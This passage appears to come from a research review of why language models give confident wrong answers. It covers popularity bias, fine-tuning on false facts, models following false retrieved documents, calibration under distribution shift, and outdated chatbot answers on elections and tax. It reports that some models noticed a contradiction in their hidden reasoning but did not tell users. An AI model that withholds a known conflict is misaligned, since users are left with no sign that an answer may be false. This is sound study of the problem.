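Fact-checkers record what chatbots assert, which shows at most how confident the chatbots sound. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) measured token probability, the probability a model assigns to the tokens in its answer. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born, and counted how often Wikipedia mentions the question's subject and the model's answer in the same article. Wrong answers had an average token probability of 0.765. For films and songs, this probability was higher when the wrong answer appeared more often alongside the subject, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.66. The link was no weaker in larger models of the same family.

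These errors show that a familiar association can make a model more confident in a wrong answer, though most are not misconceptions in the usual sense, because few people hold false beliefs about who directed a minor film. The effect isn't universal, since the correlation for birthplaces was close to zero. One model's wrong birthplaces were still typically better-known cities than the right ones, while its wrong film directors were typically more obscure.

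*On Fact and Frequency* (2025) found that the more common models rated a statement, the less likely they were to classify it as false. These ratings were the models' own estimates, not counts from their training text, so the finding is only indirect evidence that repetition affects what models accept as true.

Most wrong answers probably don't come from firmly held misconceptions. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), a model states its confidence in its answer and, separately, in several alternatives that it made up. If the model firmly holds a false belief, these confidences should add up to about the same total as when it is right. If it is suggestible, it will give high confidence to several incompatible answers, and the total will be larger. Totals were higher on questions the models got wrong, which points to suggestibility as the more common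 cause. This result is an average over ordinary questions, so there could still be a smaller group of firmly held misconceptions that the test would not reveal.

### Training models on false statements

Tests of finished chatbots can't show which training texts a falsehood came from. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight open models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They gave control models the same training with the true capitals. The models trained on false statements gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

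The next test used the models' answers in a game. A fixed program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven yes/no questions about groups of four cities. The program picked the false capital in 3% to 21% of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models. The falsehood had seemed fully learned when tested directly, but it had only partly spread to related answers.

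A test that records only which answer wins could also miss a weakened preference for the true answer. With 500 statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but the true capital's average lead in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

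Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the posts, a Qwen model repeated the claim of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 after training on neutral text and 3 after training on corrected posts. Only 7 of the 15 answers included the number 183.

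An experiment varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts taught the false story. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but called the cases arrests for arson led to the false story in 58.3% of answers. Passages that gave the false number, 183, but used the correct legal wording never did. Checking whether a model repeats the false number can therefore miss the misconception.

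The doses in these experiments were large. The bushfire passages made up 1.76% of the training text, far more than a single rumour's share of the web. The models had also learned the true capitals beforehand, whereas in pretraining a model may be trained on a myth and its correction together. Training against existing knowledge may have separate effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training models against their own beliefs can make them misaligned, meaning they behave in ways their developers did not intend.

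When false capitals had replaced the true ones in the training text, further training on the truth restored the direct answers in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But the corrected models' accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected by chance, while control models given the same correction scored 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, the corrected models scored 82.7%. This last result is probably the better guide to common misconceptions, because text on the web usually contains both a myth and its correction.

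## Conflicts between a retrieved document and what the model learned

The chatbots that repeated the rumour about Chinese cargo planes within days of its appearance had probably found it by searching the web. Many systems now search the web or a collection of documents for passages that match the user's question, and place the best matches before the question in the model's input. The model then answers from the combined text. Engineers call this retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It lets a model use information about events after its training and rare facts it never learned. Some systems retrieve only when the model's confidence is low.

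The model still has its stored knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can produce without a document. If a document contradicts that knowledge, the answer depends on which one the model uses.

### Four combinations of document and stored knowledge

| | Document right | Document wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored knowledge right** | No conflict. The answer should be right unless the model misreads the document. | The model is wrong if it follows the document. |
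| **Stored knowledge wrong** | The model is wrong if it keeps its stored answer. | The model is wrong whichever it uses, and can avoid an error only by abstaining. |

The avoidable errors are following a false document and rejecting a true one. Either is a confident error if the model remains highly confident in its answer.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often each happens by giving six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news. Each question came with a page containing the answer, and the researchers changed that answer by varying amounts. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults, which the original page gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg with no document and 30 mg with the original page. When the page said 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when it said 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20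 mg. The last two answers are both wrong, because neither the altered page nor what the model had learned gave the right dose.

When only the stored knowledge was right, the models followed the false document 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of the time. When only the document was right, they kept their own wrong answer just 4% to 7% of the time. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same imbalance across six models and ten languages. On simple factual questions, the models kept a right answer only 13.4% of the time when given a false document, but corrected a wrong answer 81.0% of the time when given a true one. They kept right answers more often, 28.4% of the time, on yes/no questions that required several steps of reasoning.

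Following retrieved documents is sensible on average. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of Wu and colleagues' questions correctly with no document and 94.1% with a true one. With a false document, it could be right only if it already knew the answer and kept it. It kept right answers 32.7% of the time, so its accuracy would be about 0.467 × 0.327, or 15%. On these figures, documents improve accuracy as long as fewer than about 60% of them are false. If 5% are false, GPT-4o would be right about 90% of the time overall, but only about 15% of the time on the questions with a false document.

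### Why earlier experiments seemed to disagree

Two earlier studies appear to disagree about how often models follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), one found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, and the other found that they followed the document about 96% of the time.

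In the first study, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. For example, a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 now said Taiwan. They tested T5, an older kind of language model that they had trained to answer questions from passages, and counted how often it still gave the original answer:

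memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers).

This leaves out replies that matched neither answer, which were common.

The ratio varies widely, which a single figure of 47% does not show. In one set of results, it was 29.5% on questions from the model's training set but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in that set. On the training questions, it rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest. Much of the tendency to keep the learned answer therefore came from memorising answers during question-answering training. Models trained with less relevant passages also relied less on the passages they were given later. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training set, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

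The second study, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), used more convincing documents. The researchers first asked eight models to answer questions and give supporting background. They then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage in favour of a different answer to each question. One passage claimed that Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited the French government's website as evidence. The researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after being shown its own supporting background, since the change suggested that the original answer was not stable.

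The 96% matches ChatGPT's result when it was given two of these passages and none supporting its own answer. It kept its answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2. Not all of the switching was harmful, because Xie and colleagues included questions that the models had answered wrongly, so some of the contradicting passages were true.

Xie and colleagues also tested the same models with Longpre and colleagues' method of swapping names, and this time the models mostly kept their own answers. Swapping a name leaves clues to the original answer in the rest of the text, as when a passage calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. Since the models were the same, their training can't explain this difference, and the coherence of the passage probably does. Both coherence and training probably contributed to the original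 gap between the two studies, because Longpre and colleagues' models had also learned to rely on memorised answers.

A later test on 31 models supports the role of coherence. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) replaced a bare false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim. Every model then gave the false answer more often, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. Coherence may not be the whole explanation, because adding an unrelated paragraph about plant cells had a comparable effect in one family of older models. In other families, the same paragraph often had the opposite effect.

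In Xie and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 kept its stored answer 65% of the time when one passage supported it and another contradicted it, compared with 9% when all the evidence contradicted it. The order of the passages also mattered. PaLM 2 kept its stored answer 39% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72% when it came second. Real systems usually retrieve several documents, so a false one may have less influence than single-document tests suggest. When Wu and colleagues added four related pages to the altered one, GPT-4o followed the false answer 38% of the time, down from 58% with the altered page alone.

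### The same false sentence in three situations

Jeripity Venkata argues that many disagreements between studies arise because researchers create the conflict in different ways. The experiment paired each of 450 questions, mostly about creative works, with a false sentence. For an obscure film directed by Gus Trikonis, for instance, the sentence named David Nutter as the director.

In the first situation, the model received only the false sentence and the question. In the second, it answered the question first, then received the false sentence later in the same conversation, presented as coming from a new source that disagreed. In the third, which covered 100 of the questions, the model received an instruction either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The last two columns appear to leave out replies that matched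 neither answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | After committing to an answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |

The instruction had the largest effect for most models. Claude gave the false answer every time under one instruction and 8% of the time under the other, although it was shown the same sentence in both cases. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini could therefore still access the stored answer after reading the document. A model given "The director is David Nutter" and then asked "Who is the director?" may be treating the question as a reading exercise. That would be a reasonable interpretation, but a user who wants to know who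 directed the film still gets a false answer.

After committing to an answer, models were more likely to abandon it when the subject was less popular, measured by Wikipedia page views. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 95% of the least popular subjects and 71% of the most popular. (The paper's table gives 95% for the least-known facts, but its discussion attributes that figure to well-known ones.) Llama's rate fell from 85% to 54%, while Gemini's barely changed. Fouilhé and colleagues found a clear effect of popularity in 17 of their 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B, so popularity does not reliably predict which answers a model will keep.

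Answering correctly at first didn't always make a model less likely to switch to a false answer. In a version of the test that reminded the model of its earlier answer within a single message, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 98% of the time, whether that earlier answer had been right or wrong. Llama switched 57% of the time when it had been right and 83% when it had been wrong.

Jeripity Venkata worked alone and scored the answers by matching strings of text, which can miss short surnames. The false documents were single artificial sentences, and the experiment didn't vary their coherence, so the explanation of the 47% and 96% figures relies on the older studies. Rates like those in the table also depend heavily on wording. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing the question could change the rate at which a model used its stored answer by up to 95 percentage points.

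Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that the documents systems actually retrieve rarely conflict with what the model learned, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject a document. Her group also found that false documents more easily override a model's knowledge of facts that never change than its knowledge of facts that change over time. Users would want the reverse, since a document is most likely to be a needed update when the fact can change.

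### How a document changes confidence

Token probability and agreement between sampled answers both depend on the text the model is given. A false document, like a false premise, is part of that text, so both measures can stay high when the answer is wrong.

Token probability tends to fall when a passage conflicts with what the model learned. Longpre and colleagues compared the probability of a model's answer before and after they altered the passage, and found that it was higher before the change in 64% to 74% of cases, where 50% would mean no effect. They suggest that a system could use this to decide when to abstain. But the drop was largest when the model gave neither the original answer nor the substituted one. When the model followed the altered passage on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training, the probability was higher before the change in only 52% of cases, so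 a filter on token probability would have little chance of catching those errors.

Models are more likely to follow a document when they had low confidence in their own answer before reading it, but the link is weak. Wu and colleagues found that each 10-point increase in the token probability of the stored answer lowered the rate of following the document by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. At that rate, models would follow the document only 10 to 45 points less often when the stored answer's probability was near 1 than when it was near 0. Models also followed documents with absurd values less often than those with slightly wrong values, which are harder for a user to notice.

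Wu and colleagues tried to use token probability to settle the conflict. Their program had the model answer once with the document and once without, and kept whichever answer had the higher probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3% on cases where one of the two sources was right. But the two probabilities have very different distributions and aren't directly comparable, so the researchers ranked each answer's probability among those of other answers produced in the same way. If the answer without the document has a probability of 0.80, higher than 70% of such answers, and the answer with the document has 0.95, higher than only 30% of such answers, the program now picks the answer without the document.

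Comparing ranks raised accuracy to 75.4%. It cut errors from following a false document by about two-thirds, but errors from overriding a true one rose from 2.1% to 8.5% of cases. The test contained far more false documents than a normal search would return, so in ordinary use the errors from overriding true documents could outweigh those from following false ones. The method also requires a given token probability to mean the same thing across subjects, which it did not. GPT-4o's stored answers on drug doses had an average probability of 0.82 but were right 58% of the time, while those on sports records averaged 0.50 and were right 63% of the time.

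Stated confidence changes even less in response to a contradiction. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models three passages retrieved from Wikipedia with each question. Depending on the model and the search method, the expected calibration error averaged between 0.41 and 0.58, and the AUROC between 0.55 and 0.68. Hard questions alone could produce figures this poor, so a controlled comparison is more informative. The researchers gave two of the models a passage that supported the right answer, then added two that supported a wrong one. Average stated confidence stayed about the same, while calibration error rose by 31.6% in one model and 35.1% in the other. When the added passages were irrelevant instead, average confidence rose.

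*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports more favourable results. Models were very well calibrated when one document in ten supported the right answer, particularly when confidence was measured by the model's stated confidence or by agreement between sampled answers, but calibration worsened when no document did. These results are compatible with the less favourable ones if unhelpful documents do less damage than documents that support a wrong answer. But a user who sees only a confidence score usually can't tell whether the search found a supporting document, a misleading one or neither.

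### Relevant documents that don't settle the question

A search often returns pages that are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of documents sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for determining which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The document becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

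Retrieved documents often lack the information needed to answer a question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which agreed with human labels 93% of the time on a small test set, judged the documents insufficient for 55% of the questions in one standard collection. Ideally, a model would abstain from answering such questions unless it could fill the gap from its own knowledge. Models filled the gap and answered correctly for 35% to 62% of these questions, but when they couldn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

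Adding documents also made the models abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because documents let a model answer questions it previously couldn't. Gemini's figure probably overstates the effect, since a model that declines every question is likely responding to the prompt. Joren and colleagues suspect that any contextual information makes a model more confident. Liu and colleagues' finding that irrelevant passages raise stated confidence fits this explanation, although it comes from different models.

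A model's confidence doesn't reliably reflect whether the documents contain the answer, so Joren and colleagues had a second model judge whether the documents were sufficient. A simple formula combined that judgment with the first model's confidence to decide which answers to withhold. Among the answers that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models still gave, the share that were right rose by 2% to 10%. In one test, where the model was right on only 18.4% of questions, adding the second model's judgment made no difference.

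### Whether citations solve the problem

One proposed remedy is to have the system cite its sources, so that users can check an answer without relying on the model's confidence. A citation can show that an answer matches a document, but not that the document is true. If GPT-4o had cited the altered page for its olanzapine answer, a user who opened the page would have found 45 mg there too. Joren and colleagues' measure has the same limit, because a document can be sufficient to support a false answer.

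Citations are more useful when the model has misread a true source. Given the correct page, GPT-4o still got about 14% of Wu and colleagues' drug-dose questions wrong. Claude Opus got 17% wrong, and 28% when the prompt also contained four related pages. A user who opened the cited page could find the right dose, but only by reading it closely. Citations can also expose an obviously unreliable source. In 2024, Google's AI summaries told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned erroneous or satirical pages. Readers who followed a link to a joke would probably recognise it, but they would have no similar sign that a polished page contained one wrong number.

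When a retrieved document is false, it would help more if the model said that the document contradicts what it learned. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether five recent models do this. They chose 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and had a language model write documents supporting a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test that also drew on two older sets of conflicts, only about a third of the written justifications mentioned the contradiction. Models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the right answer. Most often, a model that followed the false document gave no sign of a conflict.

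As in the experiments on unanswerable questions and false premises, the models sometimes mentioned the problem in their reasoning but did not warn the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models, from Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the contradiction considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification the user would see. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it more often in the justification.

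Luo and colleagues also embedded the false documents in realistic writing tasks, from updating personal notes to drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible. They were not consistently more cautious when the text was for official use. The models themselves rated plausibility, so experts might have ranked the documents differently. The tests used no system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. An instruction to report contradictions might have produced more warnings, since changing the instructions greatly altered the answers in Jeripity Venkata's experiment.

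## Questions unlike those on which the model was trained or tested

A retrieved document can give a model a fact it never learned. When no document answers the question, the model has to rely on its stored knowledge, and some questions fall well outside that. Machine-learning researchers call such questions out of distribution. The distribution is the mix of inputs that developers used to train or test a system, and distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the inputs the system receives later.

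It is easiest to tell whether an input is out of distribution when a system has a narrow purpose. If developers train a program to recognise animals in daytime photographs, a night photograph is out of distribution. A language model learns from much of the internet, and developers rarely publish the full training text, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a question resembles something in it. A confidence score also has its own distribution, the set of questions used to fit or test it. A question about Portuguese railways might resemble the model's training text but be unlike any of the trivia questions that a developer used to choose a confidence threshold. The threshold may then be wrong for that question even if the model can answer it correctly.

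### What the question alone can reveal

| Kind of shift | Example | What the wording reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff, the date when the training text ends | "Who won the election in May 2027?" | Often enough, if the question gives a date. "What is the rate of capital gains tax?" gives no sign that the rate has changed. |
| Invented person, place or idea | "What did the Varnholt Institute discover?" | The name may look unfamiliar, but so do many real names. |
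| Obscure but real subject | "Who built the mill in this village?" | The subject is probably obscure, but the model may still know it. |
| Greater difficulty | A puzzle that takes twenty steps instead of two | Only a rough idea, because short questions can be very hard. |
| Less-used language | A question in Marathi, spoken mainly in western India | The language, but not always whether the answer depends on local knowledge. |
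| New task or format | Finding names in social-media posts instead of company filings | Usually enough, for someone who knows what the earlier tests looked like. |

The undated tax question is the hardest to detect. Its wording is the same as before the rate changed, so a program that compares new questions with old ones will find nothing unusual. A question can also be unfamiliar in several ways at once; for example, a specialist medical question can be both obscure and hard.

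### Why a correction fitted on easy questions can fail on hard ones

Developers can correct a badly calibrated signal by marking a set of answers and checking how often the model is right at each level of confidence. If answers with a token probability of 0.99 are right 95% of the time, the program then reports 95% for such answers. This correction can be badly wrong on questions unlike those in the set, even if the signal still separates right answers from wrong ones just as well.

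Suppose a model's token probability is high for 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, on easy and hard questions alike. The model gets 900 of 1,000 easy questions right, but only 300 of 1,000 hard ones.

| Token probability | Easy: right | Easy: wrong | Easy: share right | Hard: right | Hard: wrong | Hard: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 810 | 40 | 95% | 270 | 280 | 49% |
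| Low | 90 | 60 | 60% | 30 | 420 | 7% |

A correction fitted on the easy questions assigns 95% confidence whenever the token probability is high. It assigns this confidence to 550 answers on the hard questions, and 280 of them are wrong. With perfect calibration, about 26 would be wrong, so about 254 are excess confident errors. The AUROC is 0.75 on both sets, so a test of discrimination would not reveal the problem.

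In general, let r be the share of all answers that are right, a the share of right answers with high confidence, and b the share of wrong answers with high confidence. Then

share of high-confidence answers that are right = r × a / (r × a + (1 − r) × b).

This share falls when r falls, but the correction still gives the old value. Updating the correction requires knowing how often the model is right on the new questions, which usually means marking some of the answers. Real shifts can also change a and b, and discrimination may then get worse.

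*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tests a correction of this type on nine open reasoning models. The correction converts token probability into an estimate of how often a second attempt would give the same answer, so fitting it doesn't require answers marked right or wrong. On mathematics questions from the set used for fitting, it lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.102 to 0.045. When Zollo and colleagues fitted it on one mathematics set and applied it to another, the ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for uncorrected token probability.

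A correction fitted on one set of questions can still improve calibration on another. The same method lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.290 to 0.180 when transferred between sets of trivia or science questions, and from 0.135 to 0.081 when transferred between groups of languages. The harmful result in mathematics averages transfers in both directions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of moving to harder questions. The uncorrected scores are more direct evidence on difficulty, because their calibration error rose substantially on the sets where models were less accurate.

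### Earlier evidence

Researchers knew about this problem before chatbots became popular. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues tested neural networks' confidence on data that differed from their training data. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that networks become overconfident on such data. In 2020, Kamath, Jia and Liang found the same weakness in question-answering systems.

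*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported more encouraging results. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026), it found that a model can learn to predict whether it will answer a factual question correctly, and that models' assessments of their own answers correlate moderately with accuracy. However, Amayuelas and colleagues reported in 2023 that models failed to hedge about events near their training cutoff, and Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models were not necessarily better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs.

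### When the most confident answers become less accurate

A confidence threshold is useful only if answers above it are more accurate than answers below it. Zheng and colleagues found a case where they were not, when models had to find the names of people, organisations and places in text, a narrower task than answering questions. They trained small models on about 1,000 sentences from US company filings, then tested them on more filings, financial news and general social-media posts. For each name a model found, they measured sampling agreement, the share of five further attempts that also included the name.

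At low and middle levels, agreement matched accuracy well on all three kinds of text. But on news and social media, the names with the highest agreement were less accurate than those with the next-highest. This drop appears in a chart, but its size is not given. Suppose names with 80% agreement are right 60% of the time, and names with 100% agreement only half the time. Someone who raises the threshold from 80% to 100% to be safer will then accept a less accurate set of names. The model made these errors by labelling prominent capitalised words as people or organisations in all five attempts.

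The expected calibration error (ECE) of sampling agreement did not reveal the problem. It was 0.116 on filings, 0.120 on news and 0.100 on social media. ECE weights each group by its size, so if a tenth of the names are in the top group and their accuracy is 50 points below their confidence, the group adds only 0.05.

The most useful signal also changed with the text. Token probability averaged over the whole output had an AUROC of 0.839 on filings but 0.626 on social media, while the AUROC for the probability of the name alone fell only from 0.801 to 0.721. Most of the output was punctuation and labels that the format required, and the model wrote these with near certainty whatever the text was about. The average token probability therefore stayed above 0.9 on social-media posts even when the names were wrong. BERT, an older type of model, had the highest AUROC on filings, 0.922, but its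 AUROC on social media was 0.615.

Abstention worked as long as the shift was moderate. On filings, keeping only the 40% of sentences with the names the model was most confident about reduced the share with an error from 34.3% to below 2%. On news, keeping only a small share of sentences reduced the error share from 58.8% to about 15–25%. About 95% of the social-media posts had an error, and no signal could identify a reliable group large enough to be useful. The main model had only half a billion parameters, so the reversal at the highest confidence levels may be rare in current chatbots.

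### Invented subjects, recent events and missing values

Şenol and colleagues tested 14 chat models on 3,000 questions that they expected the models to be unable to answer. A quarter of the questions were about invented people, places, organisations, works or ideas, a quarter were about events after the models' training cutoffs, and a quarter were about obscure facts. The rest came with a document and asked for a value that had been blacked out. The researchers switched off web search and rejected any response for which the provider reported hidden reasoning.

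A program labelled each response as an abstention, a hedged answer, a correct unhedged answer, or a wrong unhedged answer. The confident errors in the table are the wrong answers worded without hedging. The last column gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the confidence levels that models gave afterwards for their unhedged answers.

| Model | Abstained or hedged | Right, unhedged | Wrong, unhedged | ECE of stated confidence |
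|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86.1% | 2.7% | 11.1% | 0.42 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57.4% | 10.3% | 32.3% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.9% | 3.7% | 39.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.0% | 8.9% | 63.1% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 7.2% | 65.3% | 0.70 |

Claude 5 Sonnet had the best calibration of the 14 models, but about 61% of its unhedged answers were wrong. That figure is high partly because half of the questions were designed to have no answer that could count as right.

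The program also missed many hedges and abstentions. Compared with the labels two people gave 560 of the responses, it overstated the rate of unhedged wrong answers by about 15 percentage points on average. It overstated the rate less for the Claude models, so the table exaggerates their lead. The four Claude models in the test still had the four best overall scores under the human labels.

These results also include good evidence that models can recognise what they don't know. For 259 of the documents, the researchers asked the same question with the value blacked out and with it restored. The models abstained or hedged 96.6% of the time when the value was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was present, so a general reluctance to answer can't explain the abstentions. They probably abstained or hedged less often on the full set of 750 documents, where their average score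 implies a rate of at most about 90%.

Models differed far more on invented subjects. Their scores imply that the best model abstained or hedged on at least 91% of these questions, and the worst on at most 14%. The researchers did not ask matching questions about real subjects, so the best model may have scored well partly because it is cautious in general. There is reason to suspect this because the models in Wang and colleagues' experiments on false premises often rejected true statements they couldn't confirm.

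A model's score on invented subjects strongly predicted its score on recent events, with a correlation of 0.95 across the 14 models, but it did not predict how the model handled missing values. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented subjects and first on missing values, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented subjects and eleventh on missing values. With so few models, a moderate link between the two abilities is still possible, but a developer who wants a chatbot to notice gaps in retrieved documents would need to test that directly.

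Stated confidence was hard to interpret when a model abstained. The researchers had told the models to report 0 if they gave no answer, but the share of abstentions that came with a 0 ranged from 7% to 80%, depending on the model. Some models typically reported 0.95 or more when they abstained, perhaps as a measure of confidence in the decision to abstain. Software that reads only the number could mistake "I don't know" for a highly confident answer.

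### Language and local knowledge

A question in a less-used language may be unfamiliar to a model because of the language or the subject. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026), an October study, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 English trivia questions and their Marathi translations. It also used 201 new questions that native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports, such as which part of the city of Nashik was the subject of a 2022 tribunal order against felling trees. Each model stated its confidence before and after answering. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

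| Model and time of rating | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local Marathi questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Translation affected calibration little for GPT-5.4 and modestly for Claude, while the local questions made it much worse for both. Discrimination was also poor on the local questions. The AUROC for the models' confidence before answering was close to chance, at 0.521 for GPT-5.4 and 0.558 for Claude.

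Kale warns that local knowledge may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of Marathi questions differ in other ways. For example, people wrote the local questions from news reports and marked the answers by hand, with partial credit. Equally obscure questions about local news in an English-speaking town would help separate the effect of obscurity from the effect of language.

Changing the task affected Claude's calibration even more than changing the subject did. Its ECE after answering in English was 0.077 on trivia, 0.108 on mathematics and 0.472 on logic puzzles. A threshold chosen on trivia would therefore work poorly on puzzles. The experiment limited each response to 450 tokens, which may have cut off longer reasoning and caused some of the puzzle errors.

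### Outdated rules and regional differences

Full Fact's ten-week benchmark, published in October 2026, covers everyday questions for which the right answer can change or depend on where the user lives. Staff marked by hand chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact found the answers to many of the questions reliable and accurate. Other answers were outdated or wrongly applied rules to the whole UK, a handful were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

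A chatbot that gives an outdated figure needs newer information, but one that gives a single rule for the whole UK may already be able to state the rules for each nation. Medical prescriptions, an example from outside the benchmark, are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, while England charges many adults for them. If a user asks what a prescription costs without naming a nation, the chatbot should give the different rules or ask where the user lives. A confident answer that gives only the English price could be correct for England and still mislead a user in Cardiff.

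### How far web search solves the problem of recency

A correct document can help a great deal, as it did in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but to get a recent fact right the chatbot has to search, find a current page and use it instead of older ones. The UK consumer organisation Which? found that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews both quoted rates of capital gains tax that had not applied since October 2024. Google generates its Overviews from search results, so a lack of search can't explain its error. Old pages often stay online and can look as authoritative as current ones. Such errors could reach many people. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that, according to Google, AI Overviews has 2.5 billion users a month.

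Elections are a good test of whether chatbots have current information, because deadlines and candidates change each time. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots, including AI Overviews and the search service Perplexity. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings.

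EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an earlier study of news questions, found a similar level of errors. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* reports that 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. These totals combine errors with several causes, so they don't measure how much search helps. That would require comparing the same chatbot's answers with search on and off.

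Search can also introduce errors, as it probably did with the rumour about Chinese cargo planes. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026) describes a Washington Post investigation in which some chatbots repeated misinformation from AI-generated websites. Recent pages can be unreliable, and a local election may have few other pages to check them against.

A system that searches only when the model's confidence is low works badly for facts that have changed. A model trained on thousands of mentions of an old tax rate may give that rate a token probability near 1 and repeat it on every attempt. The system would then skip the search that could have corrected the answer.

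## Whether confident errors fall where users most need reliability

A wrong answer about a drug dose can do serious harm, unlike most wrong answers about who directed a film. If confident errors fell mostly on questions about films, people could tolerate a fair number of them. Some researchers argue that confidence instead fails where people need it most. Whether they are right depends on what "need" means. It can mean at least four things, each requiring a different test.

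| Kind of need | Example | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | A parent asks how much paracetamol to give a baby. | Questions where an error is costly, against equally hard ones where it is cheap |
| Unable to check | A patient asks whether two rarely used drugs interact. | Questions whose answers the user can't verify, against ones the user can |
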